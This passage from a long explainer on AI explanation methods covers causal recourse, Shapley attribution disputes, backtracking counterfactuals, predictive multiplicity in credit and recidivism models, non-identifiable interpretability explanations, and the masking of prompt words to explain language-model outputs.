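Counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals gives each feature an attribution score. If a search returned the applicant's two irreducible sets, each of her three faults would score 1/2, whereas their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A poster by Mothilal and colleagues compares such scores with SHAP's on a small model that gives a positive answer when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For an input where both features are 1, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.69 and x₂ a score of 0.28. DiCE gives them 1.00 and 0.98, because lowering either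 one far enough changes the answer.

The disagreement was larger on a hospital model that uses over 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted. DiCE ranked triage measurements highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic details. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley values and counterfactual counts coincide if the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. Without those conditions, two analysts using different methods could reach very different views of the hospital model.

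### Missed causes in neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often apply the but-for test to its parts. They replace the activity of one component, such as a neuron, with its average or its value on a different input, and see whether the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this practice shares two known faults of the test.

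The more obvious fault is that it misses overdetermined causes. If two neurons do the same job, silencing either one changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would solve this, but there are far too many. Mueller recommends also switching on components that are normally off. This works on the points system too. Removing the debt from the applicant's file did not reveal its influence, but adding high debt to a file whose only fault is missed payments does, because it turns an approval into a refusal.

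How often this happens in practice is less clear. Redundancy is common in trained networks, but Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one produces a measurable drop. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so the final account can still omit small contributions.

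The other fault is that dependence is not always transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, one component of a network may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, while the first has no overall effect on the output. Halpern has shown that dependence is transitive if every route from the first component to the output runs through the second, and the first can set the second to any of its values. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of single neurons.

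A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output may therefore leave out how the network builds its intermediate steps. Earlier work had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The trace included an internal feature for "the next item in a sequence", but none of the earlier features that led to it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature as the target instead of the final output, and found that it draws on earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

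### When one input affects another

Mothilal and colleagues assume that each feature can change without affecting the others, which is often false of a person's life.

Take the lender that approves anyone whose income and savings, in thousands of pounds, add up to at least 100. For the applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20, the closest counterfactual was an income of 80. Now suppose that people save a quarter of any extra income, so that

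savings = 0.25 × income + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects savings. Working out what a rise would do takes three steps. The applicant's present figures show that u is 5, because 0.25 × 60 is 15. We then set income to a new value, say 76, and leave u alone. Finally, we recalculate savings, which rise to 24. The total is now 100, so a rise of 16 is enough where 20 seemed necessary.

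The effect can also work against her. If a better-paid job means moving to an expensive city, and each extra unit of income lowers her savings by 0.25, then an income rise of 20 increases the total by only 15. She does what the explanation suggested, but the lender refuses her again because she needed a rise of nearly 27.

*Algorithmic Recourse* proves that, in general, changing only the features a counterfactual explanation names is guaranteed to produce the promised profile if and only if those features affect no others. Its method therefore searches for the intervention that takes the least effort instead of the nearest profile. In a test on German credit data, a model classed a 32-year-old man as a bad risk. The nearest profile with a better outcome was that of a 38-year-old man, so following it would mean waiting six years. The intervention that took the least effort was to reapply the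 following year for $800 less, and the method accounted for the shorter repayment period of a smaller loan.

Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the actions implied by ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the least-effort interventions for one type of model and 65% more for another. Ordinary counterfactuals could not have done better, because the method chooses the action that requires the least effort under its causal model, and the same model was used for the comparison. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends on equations that the researchers fitted to the data themselves.

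Thinking in terms of interventions also separates features that can change from those that someone can set directly. A credit score can change, but nobody can set it directly, so advice should target its causes. An action can also add to an existing influence without replacing it. Suppose the applicant gets a pay rise of 8 and a gift of 10 from her family while still saving a quarter of her extra income. Her savings go up by 12 and her total reaches 100. A calculation that set her savings to 30 would leave out the 2 she saved from her pay rise and wrongly predict another refusal.

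### Advice under uncertain causal knowledge

These calculations require knowing which features affect which others, and the exact equations that relate them. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when the features acted on affect others, no amount or type of data can in general replace knowledge of the true equations.

Even a randomised trial may not show how a change would affect a particular person. Suppose half of all people save regularly, and a trial of a budgeting course finds that half of those who take it save, as do half of those who don't. The course might have no effect on anyone, or it might reverse everyone's habits, so that savers stop and non-savers start. Taking the course would help an applicant who doesn't save only in the second case.

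Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice that will probably work. The first assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It considers all the functions that fit the data and recommends an action only if the expected output clears the threshold, optionally by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. This is more robust but less personal, since the applicant may respond differently from the average. In their experiments on simulated and partly simulated loan data, both methods were more reliable than using a single estimated set of equations.

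Suppose an adviser knows only that the applicant will save between 5% and 45% of any extra income, with every rate in between equally likely. A rise of 16 is then enough only half the time. A rise of just over 19 is enough at any rate in the range, so she needs about 3 more to be certain. The plain counterfactual's advice to aim for a rise of 20 is also safe here, though slightly more than she needs. Ignoring causal effects is harmful mainly when they work against the person, as in the expensive city.

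Both methods still require information about which features affect which. Experts can often draw a diagram of these effects, but it can be wrong, and deriving one from records of past applicants requires further assumptions.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Correlated inputs also complicate Shapley values, because researchers disagree about which values should replace the removed features. The conditional approach draws replacements from cases with the same values for the remaining features, while the interventional approach draws them from all cases.

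Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP defined the method using the conditional approach and used the interventional approach as a convenient approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that this made the method worse, because the interventional approach was already correct.

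Their simplest example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. The interventional approach credits all of that to the first input. The conditional approach splits the credit equally, giving 1/4 even to the input the model ignores, because anyone who learns the second input also learns the first.

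Janzing and colleagues point out that one can set the program's inputs at will, regardless of how the real features affect one another. Explaining the program therefore requires no causal knowledge of the world.

The example of the lender that adds income and savings shows what each approach measures. Suppose applicants have an average income of 80 and average savings of 25. The average total is then 105, and the refused applicant's total of 80 is 25 below it. Suppose also that each unit of income adds 0.25 to savings, as before, and that people with 1 less in savings earn 2 less on average. The table divides the shortfall of 25 between her income and her savings. Its last row uses interventions on her actual income and savings instead of on the figures in her file.

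| Approach | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −20 | −5 | How does each entry in the file affect the program's total? |
| Conditional | −17.5 | −7.5 | How much does learning each entry change what an observer expects the total to be? |
| Intervention in her life | −22.5 | −2.5 | How does each feature affect the total, including through other features? |

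Savings get more credit in the second row because low savings are a sign of low income. Income gets more credit in the third row because it produces some of the savings.

Janzing and colleagues are right that an input the program never used cannot help explain why it refused an applicant. But the interventional approach can produce inputs unlike any in the data, such as unequal values for the two inputs that always match. Conditional scores, like cohort Shapley, help an auditor check whether decisions track race even though race is not an input. An applicant cannot learn from either of the first two rows what would happen if she earned more. Researchers are still working on how to bring causal knowledge into attribution. Measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context", according to the subtitle of *cc-Shapley* (2026).

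### Backtracking

All the counterfactuals so far change something and leave its past alone. In ordinary speech, people don't always read counterfactuals this way. In a standard example, a court orders an execution, a captain passes on the signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? An interventionist says no, because even if the first rifle had jammed, perhaps, the order would still stand and the second rifleman would still fire. Someone else might say yes, because these riflemen always obey, so the first would have held his fire only if there had been no order, and then neither would have fired.

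The second answer, a backtracking counterfactual, keeps the causal laws intact and traces the change back to different earlier circumstances. Psychologists have found that people reason in both ways. They backtrack more when asked what would have caused the imagined change, and mostly don't when asked about its effects.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave this way of reasoning its first general mathematical form. Consider what would have happened if the refused applicant's savings had been 24 instead of 20. An intervention on savings leaves her income at 60, for a total of 84. If we backtrack, savings must still equal 0.25 × income + u, so income, u or both must have been different.

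| What was different | Income | u | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only u, for example because of a gift | 60 | 9 | 24 | 84 |
| Only income | 76 | 5 | 24 | 100 |
| Both | 68 | 7 | 24 | 92 |

The lender would have approved her in the second row and refused her in the others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative circumstances, given the actual ones, to choose between such possibilities. Small changes are normally more probable than large ones. If income typically varies four times as much as u, the last row is the most likely.

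The same method can explain a decision. We suppose that the lender had approved the applicant and ask which features she would most likely have had. With the same distribution, the answer is an income of about 75.4 and savings of about 24.6. Wachter and colleagues' method gives an income of 80 with savings still at 20, which ignores the way savings usually grow with income. The backtracking answer describes a more typical person, but it isn't a plan for the applicant because it includes a small change in u, which may be a gift she didn't receive.

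In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Beckers argued for a different causal notion. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, that paper criticised Wachter and colleagues for abandoning the interventionist reading of counterfactuals on which the causal modelling tradition rests. Beckers's later paper with von Kügelgen and colleagues keeps interventions for recourse, where a person will actually change something and live with the consequences. It suggests that backtracking may be better for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision.

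For contesting a decision, this seems only partly right. If the applicant complains that a clerk mistyped her debt, the right comparison still holds all other inputs fixed, as Wachter and colleagues do. Backtracking is more useful when the entry is correct and she wants to know what usually distinguishes similar applicants whom the lender approves.

Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention because it depends only on how background circumstances determine the features, not on which feature affects which. Suppose two features are always equal. The first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or a shared circumstance may cause both, and backtracking gives the same answers in all three cases. This makes the answers easier to obtain but useless for deciding which feature to change.

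Another problem is that unrestricted backtracking allows any circumstance to change, including ones irrelevant to the question and ones that should stay fixed, such as a person's place of birth. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, therefore have the user list the background circumstances that may differ (the scope) and hold all the others at their actual values. In the savings example, a scope containing only u gives the first row of the table, and one containing only the circumstances behind her income gives the second. If the scope is too narrow, the imagined change may be impossible, and the method then returns no answer. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes a related point about definitions of causation, which can range from allowing backtracking to forbidding it depending on which variables one holds fixed.

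The user still has to say how likely the permitted changes are. De Aguas and Jullum stress that the user generally cannot learn this from data, because records contain only the circumstances people had, not the ones a particular person would have had instead. They recommend trying several assumptions to see how much the explanation changes. For the applicant with savings of 24, reasonable assumptions put the total between 84 and 100, and the lender would have approved her only at the very top of that range.

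## Different mechanisms that fit the same evidence

An investigator who has correctly identified the inputs that caused a loan refusal may still not know whether the lender could just as well have used another model that would have approved the applicant. The investigator may also not know how the lender's model works out its answers, since different calculations can produce exactly the same decisions.

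### Equally accurate models that disagree

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that each may give a different account of how the data arose. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people describe the same crime in credible but incompatible ways. He worried that people would treat one model's explanation as a finding about the world. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given type whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's.

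*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) focuses on the people who receive predictions. Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to loans. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers, and only those who had exactly one of two accounts repaid. No linear model can classify all four combinations of accounts correctly, but four different linear models each get three right.

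| Borrowers (25 in each group) | Repaid? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither account | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the first account | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Only the second account | Yes | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Both accounts | No | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model predicts correctly for 75 borrowers, so the lender can't use accuracy to choose between them. But any two of the models disagree about 50 borrowers.

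Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the chosen model for one competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor disagrees with the chosen model. Here, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

### How many people are affected

To measure ambiguity, Marx and colleagues took each person in turn and searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction. They counted the person as affected if this model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Across eight American datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, between 4% and 53% of people were affected. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the figure was 44%, and switching to a single competing model could change 17% of predictions. In a related dataset on violent offences,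 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants were affected.

Two of the COMPAS models had the same error rate but made opposite predictions for one defendant. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 points to the risk score in the first model and 10.3 in the second, so an explanation of the first would give youth little weight.

Two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so two models that each have a 10% error rate can disagree about at most 20% of people. The best COMPAS model was wrong about a third of the time, which allowed much more disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same point about medicine, where some patients' predictions depend only on the random numbers used in training.

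*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports more reassuring results from Catalonia. The study used records of about 17,500 releases from prison to build alternatives to RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. It produced 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though the points given for each feature differed greatly between models. The models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed about people close to the threshold.

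The two studies' results are closer than they seem. If all 78 models agree about 70% of people, the other 30% could have received a different prediction, which is well within the range Marx and colleagues found. The true share may be higher, because Singh and Castillo searched for fair models, not for models that disagree. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% when they searched for disagreement, but only 10% when they fitted 1,100 models in an ordinary way.

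However, Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower the risk score, and many of the models an exhaustive search finds would probably fail this requirement. The amount of multiplicity therefore depends on whether one counts every model that exists or only those a sensible developer might have used.

### Advice that works for one model only

Multiplicity also affects people whom all the models refuse, because the models may require different changes. Take the lender that approves anyone whose income and savings, in thousands of pounds, add up to at least 100. Suppose an equally accurate model adds income to three times savings and requires at least 150. Both models refuse an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20. The distances below again divide changes in income by 10 and changes in savings by 5.

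| Income | Savings | Distance | Income + savings (100 needed) | Income + 3 × savings (150 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 80, refuse | 120, refuse |
| 80 | 20 | 2 | 100, approve | 140, refuse |
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 90, refuse | 150, approve |
| 75 | 25 | 2.5 | 100, approve | 150, approve |

The second and third rows show the closest counterfactuals for the two models, and each fails under the other model. The last row shows the closest change that satisfies both models, which is larger than either. If the lender switches from one model to the other while the applicant is following the advice, the larger change will still work.

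In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) measured this loss with 24 linear models of German credit data. The test cases were applicants whom at least half the models rejected, and they could change their features by a total distance of up to 2 standard deviations. On average, an applicant could satisfy 92.5% of the models individually. Only 64.4% of applicants could satisfy every model even with a different change for each, and 57.2% could do it with a single change. Most of the loss therefore came from applicants who had at least one model they could not satisfy, and a smaller part from applicants who could satisfy each model but not all of them with the same change.

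With a distance limit of 5, Jabbari's method found a common change for 99.7% of applicants. But that limit allows a change of five standard deviations in a single feature, or more than two in each of five features, which few real applicants could make.

### Explanations that hold across many models

Jabbari's method works like a repeated game in which one player proposes the best change for the current weighting of the models, and an opponent then gives more weight to the models that the change satisfies least. The models can be of different types, but the method protects applicants only against those used in the search. On one credit dataset, every change satisfied all 24 linear models used in the search, but none satisfied all of another 50 that the search had not used.

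Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, avoid listing the models. For linear models, they approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the weights θ of the best model. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is

θᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

Here ε is the tolerated increase in error, and H describes how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from θ. The search returns the closest input for which this lowest score still reaches the threshold. The subtracted term is a safety margin, which is larger where the data constrain the score less. On the 50 extra models on which Jabbari's method failed, ElliCE succeeded 99% of the time, but the comparison favours ElliCE because Jabbari drew those models from the same kind of ellipsoid.

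Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance always makes the counterfactual more distant. They also compared methods on neural networks trained on credit data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. Their counterfactuals had an average distance of 5.06 and worked for every network in a set made by altering the original weights. Those from an earlier method, T:Rex, were closer, at 2.77, but almost none worked for the whole set.

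A lender can also have several models vote on an application. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, point out that counterfactuals made for one of the voting models typically fail for others on the winning side. Their method chooses the decision and the advice together by looking for the largest group of models that make the same decision about the applicant and whose counterfactuals work for every model in the group. The decision may differ from the majority's, but in their tests accuracy stayed about the same.

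Other proposals deal with the disagreement itself. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adjusts the models' predictions to bring them closer together, which makes them somewhat less accurate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems search for equally accurate models and tell the organisations that use their systems about conflicting predictions.

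These methods make sense when nobody knows which model the lender will use to assess the applicant next time. The lender could remove that uncertainty, without asking her to do more, by promising to honour its advice for a year.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Retraining can also change which feature seems most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

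- It is faithful, so it matches the order of importance in the model it describes.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model with different random numbers.
- It is complete, so for any two features it says which is more important.

The proof is short. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so training sometimes produces a model that relies more on income and sometimes one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other. If the ranking is stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one model. The researchers checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

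In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature-importance rankings. The effect can be large in gradient boosting, a common method that adds up many small decision trees. When two features are correlated, the model draws most of the information they share from whichever one the first tree happens to use. In an idealised analysis, that feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. The factor is about 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8, even though the two features are equally informative.

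Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which makes reversals in the feature ranking rare. The resulting ranking is incomplete, however, because equally informative features are tied. The average also describes a collection of models. An applicant who wants to know why one stored model rejected her doesn't need stability across retrained models, because what that model relied on doesn't depend on how another training run would have turned out.

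### Two programs with the same eight answers

Models can also agree on every case in the data but reach their answers differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other relying on factors such as income and tax history. An investigator who could run both models might expose the difference by changing the gender entry, because this would create combinations of inputs that are missing from the data. For some programs, however, changing the inputs cannot reveal how their mechanisms differ.

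Two different lending programs can refuse exactly the same applicants. The lender's program gives 4 points for missed payments, 1 for high debt and 1 for a short history, and refuses anyone with 5 or more points. Its rival uses no points and refuses anyone with missed payments and either high debt or a short history.

| Faults in the file | Points program: total | Rival program: missed payments? | Rival program: debt or short history? | Decision of both |
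|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, high debt, short history | 6 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Missed payments, high debt | 5 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Missed payments, short history | 5 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Missed payments | 4 | Yes | No | Approve |
| High debt, short history | 2 | No | Yes | Approve |
| High debt | 1 | No | Yes | Approve |
| Short history | 1 | No | Yes | Approve |
| None | 0 | No | No | Approve |

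The table lists every possible file, and the two programs make the same decision on each. An applicant's irreducible sets, the Shapley values of her refusal and the probability that a fault was necessary depend only on the decisions in the last column, so they are the same for both programs. More tests or a better attribution method would not distinguish them. Other programs also make the same decisions, such as one that gives 3, 1 and 1 points and refuses at 4.

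Anyone who can read the code can see which program the lender uses. A neural network is harder to read because the steps of its calculation come from training rather than from its developers, and they are stored as a large set of unlabeled numerical weights.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers often lack the evidence to decide between rival explanations of a neural network. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

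The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. The first is underspecification, where there are too few observations, or the observations are too limited, to show which explanation is right, as with the lender's two programs. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns, including attribution scores. The second is overdetermination, where the network actually contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient on their own. This mainly affects methods that switch off parts of the network.

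Both make an explanation non-identifiable, meaning the available evidence could not single it out even in principle. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how its errors are measured. It is identifiable if exactly one explanation of the permitted form has the smallest average error on those questions.

The paper's worked example is a tiny network with one input that is either on or off. Two internal parts, A and B, copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. A common test of an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and see whether the output stays the same. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all pass this test. Forcing one part on while the input is off tells these explanations apart.

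| Test | Actual network | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on | On | On | On | On |
| Input off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Input off, A forced on | On | On | Off | On |
| Input off, B forced on | On | Off | On | On |

A preference for simple explanations would have ruled out the correct one here and given no basis for choosing between the other two, which are mirror images of each other.

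The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification, and using more varied interventions to address overdetermination. More varied interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot increase it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

### Counting explanations in small networks

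In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network that computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two layers of three units each between the inputs and the output. An explanation had to specify which logical steps the network carries out and which units carry them out.

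They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or". They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Different mechanisms can fit the same evidence even in a single unit. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, so its activity is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count any activity above 0 as "yes", the unit computes "or". If we count only 2 as "yes", it computes "and". The activity alone doesn't determine which threshold we should use.

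They also worked in the other direction, starting from two logical procedures and looking for places in the network that could be carrying them out. In this stricter test, they replaced an internal value with the one it would have had on a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the procedure. Both procedures passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements.

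Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

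Evidence from inside a network can rule out a proposed procedure, even one that gives all the right answers, if no units behave like its intermediate steps. But several groups of units may perform the same function, and the same activity may fit more than one interpretation.

These numbers are not a good guide to what to expect in a large language model. The networks were tiny, and a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself, which is easy when a network has more parts than it needs. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

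### Comparison with random networks

A researcher can at least rule out the possibility that a method would have found the same thing in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same analysis to copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + k)/(B + 1).

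With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple model, to predict from the layer's activity whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random copies of BERT, no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of its random counterparts. A likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn which responses go with positive sentences. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than random ones.

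This shows that success above guessing was weak evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. Attribution methods need the same check, since maps of a model's important pixels can still look plausible after its weights are randomised.

Besides comparing a trained network with one that has random weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the correct answers or use a partly trained version of the network. Each comparison tests something different, but none would distinguish between two good explanations of the same trained network. To do that, researchers have to state the rival explanation and find a test for which the two predict different results.

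### When the difference matters

Both Méloux and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* take seriously the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it correctly predicts what the system will do and what will happen when someone intervenes. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. On this view, it doesn't matter which of the lender's two programs refused the applicant, because the same counterfactuals about her file are true of both.

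This seems right for her purposes. A realist would object that the lender runs a particular program and that an explanation should identify it. But to identify it, the realist also needs evidence that distinguishes the candidates, so the practical task is the same.

The pragmatic standard is also more demanding than it sounds, because it depends on which interventions people will want to make. The explanation "only A matters" correctly predicts everything the two-part network does when no one intervenes. But an engineer who relied on it to stop an unwanted behaviour would switch off A, and the behaviour would continue through B. Likewise, the lender's programs behave differently once someone tries to lower the threshold from 5 points to 4.

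Rival explanations can also predict different decisions on new inputs. Suppose the debt entry is really a count of overdue loans, and no applicant so far has had more than one. The points program adds a point for each loan, while the other program checks only whether there are any. Then someone applies with five overdue loans, no missed payments and a long history. The points program gives her 5 points and refuses her, while the other approves her. An investigator could have found this difference earlier by entering a 5, but would have had to think of trying a value that had never appeared in a file.

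## Editing the prompts of language models

An investigator can test a new debt figure by typing a number into the lender's program, which returns one of two decisions. A language model instead takes a text of any length, called the prompt, and writes another text in reply. When the reply is abusive, biased or wrong, developers may want to know which part of the prompt was responsible. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt the search for irreducible sets to this problem and identify four obstacles.

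An open-ended reply contains no decision to reverse, so Goethals and colleagues pass each reply to a classifier, a separate model that checks for one characteristic such as toxicity, and treat its output as the decision. The classifier's accuracy therefore limits the quality of the explanation.

Word order matters in a prompt, but the original search treated a document as an unordered collection of words. The new method keeps the text in order and lets the user choose what to change, from single words to whole documents. As with any masking method, the user must also choose a replacement, and text offers many options, including deletion, blanks and synonyms. Goethals and colleagues mostly use underscores, which indicate to the model that something is hidden.

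Randomness is the biggest obstacle to explaining a language model's output by editing its prompt. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive. Since running the same prompt again can turn a negative story into a positive one, such a change after removing "horrible" can't be attributed to the removal. But removing the word does change the distribution of stories. Without it, the average tone rose above zero, the neutral point, although many stories were still negative.

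### Masking parts of a prompt

The search needs a score that sums up many replies, such as the share that are toxic, and a threshold for that score. It then works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, classify each reply and compute the score. Stop if the score doesn't exceed the threshold, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask one piece of the prompt, run the altered prompt the same number of times and compute the new score. Do this for every piece.
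3. Record each piece that brings the score below the threshold by itself.
4. Test sets of the remaining pieces in the same way, starting with the smallest sets and the pieces that lowered the score most. As in the original search, skip sets that contain a known explanation. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The right score depends on what the user cares about. An average suits someone who wants stories to be cheerful on the whole, but a company that wants its chatbot never to be abusive needs to look at the rare abusive replies.

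Goethals and colleagues tried the method on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B.

| Case study | Pieces masked | Runs per prompt | Threshold | Average pieces per explanation (LLaMA, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Words | 10 | Half the replies lean right | 1.12, 1.04 |
| Toxicity | Words | 100 | 5% of replies are toxic | 1.08, 1.15 |
| Sentiment | Sentences | 10 | Average tone is neutral | 2.16, 2.22 |

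In the first case study, the models wrote news articles from real headlines. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" lowered the count to 3, as did masking "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump" lowered it to 0, but masking the word "to" also lowered it to 1. Since "to" has little political meaning, OLMo may have been reacting to the gap itself.

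Goethals and colleagues then picked the 20 words that appeared in OLMo's explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. Among headlines they had not yet analysed, the 100 with the most of these words led to right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. This is decent evidence that the words matter, but they did not test the effect of replacing other words in the same headlines.

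Toxic replies were much rarer. One prompt, about the right-wing news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag, produced them in 9 of 100 runs with LLaMA. Masking "Bannon", the name of the site's former head, reduced this to 0, but so did masking "Under". Goethals and colleagues also built new prompts for OLMo from words in the explanations, to see whether the explanations could help people who test models for harmful behaviour. These prompts produced toxic replies 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words in the most troublesome original prompts. They report no significance test for this small difference.

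In the third case study, the models continued long story prompts. One prompt contained a mock argument about the right to own a dog, and LLaMA's continuations of it had an average negativity of 0.96 out of 1. Masking two sentences that called it immoral to infringe on dog ownership and to use coercion against a dog reduced the average to zero.

Unlike the first study, this one also tested rewording randomly chosen sentences. Across OLMo's prompts, rewording the sentences named in the explanations reduced average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while rewording the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewording any sentences, whether or not the explanations named them. The comparison is slightly biased against the explanations, though, because in 31.6% of cases the random choice included a sentence that an explanation had named.

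### How many runs are enough

The drop from 8 right-leaning articles in 10 to 3 in 10 when "RFK" was masked could be due to chance. If masking had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 7% of the time, which is how often it appears when the 20 articles, 11 of them right-leaning, are randomly split into two groups of ten. The same calculation gives 0.3% for a drop from 9 toxic replies in 100 to none, and 12% for OLMo's drop from 6 in 100 to 1 in 100 when "Breitbart" was masked.

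To plan an experiment, let p be the rate with the original prompt and q the rate after the edit. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

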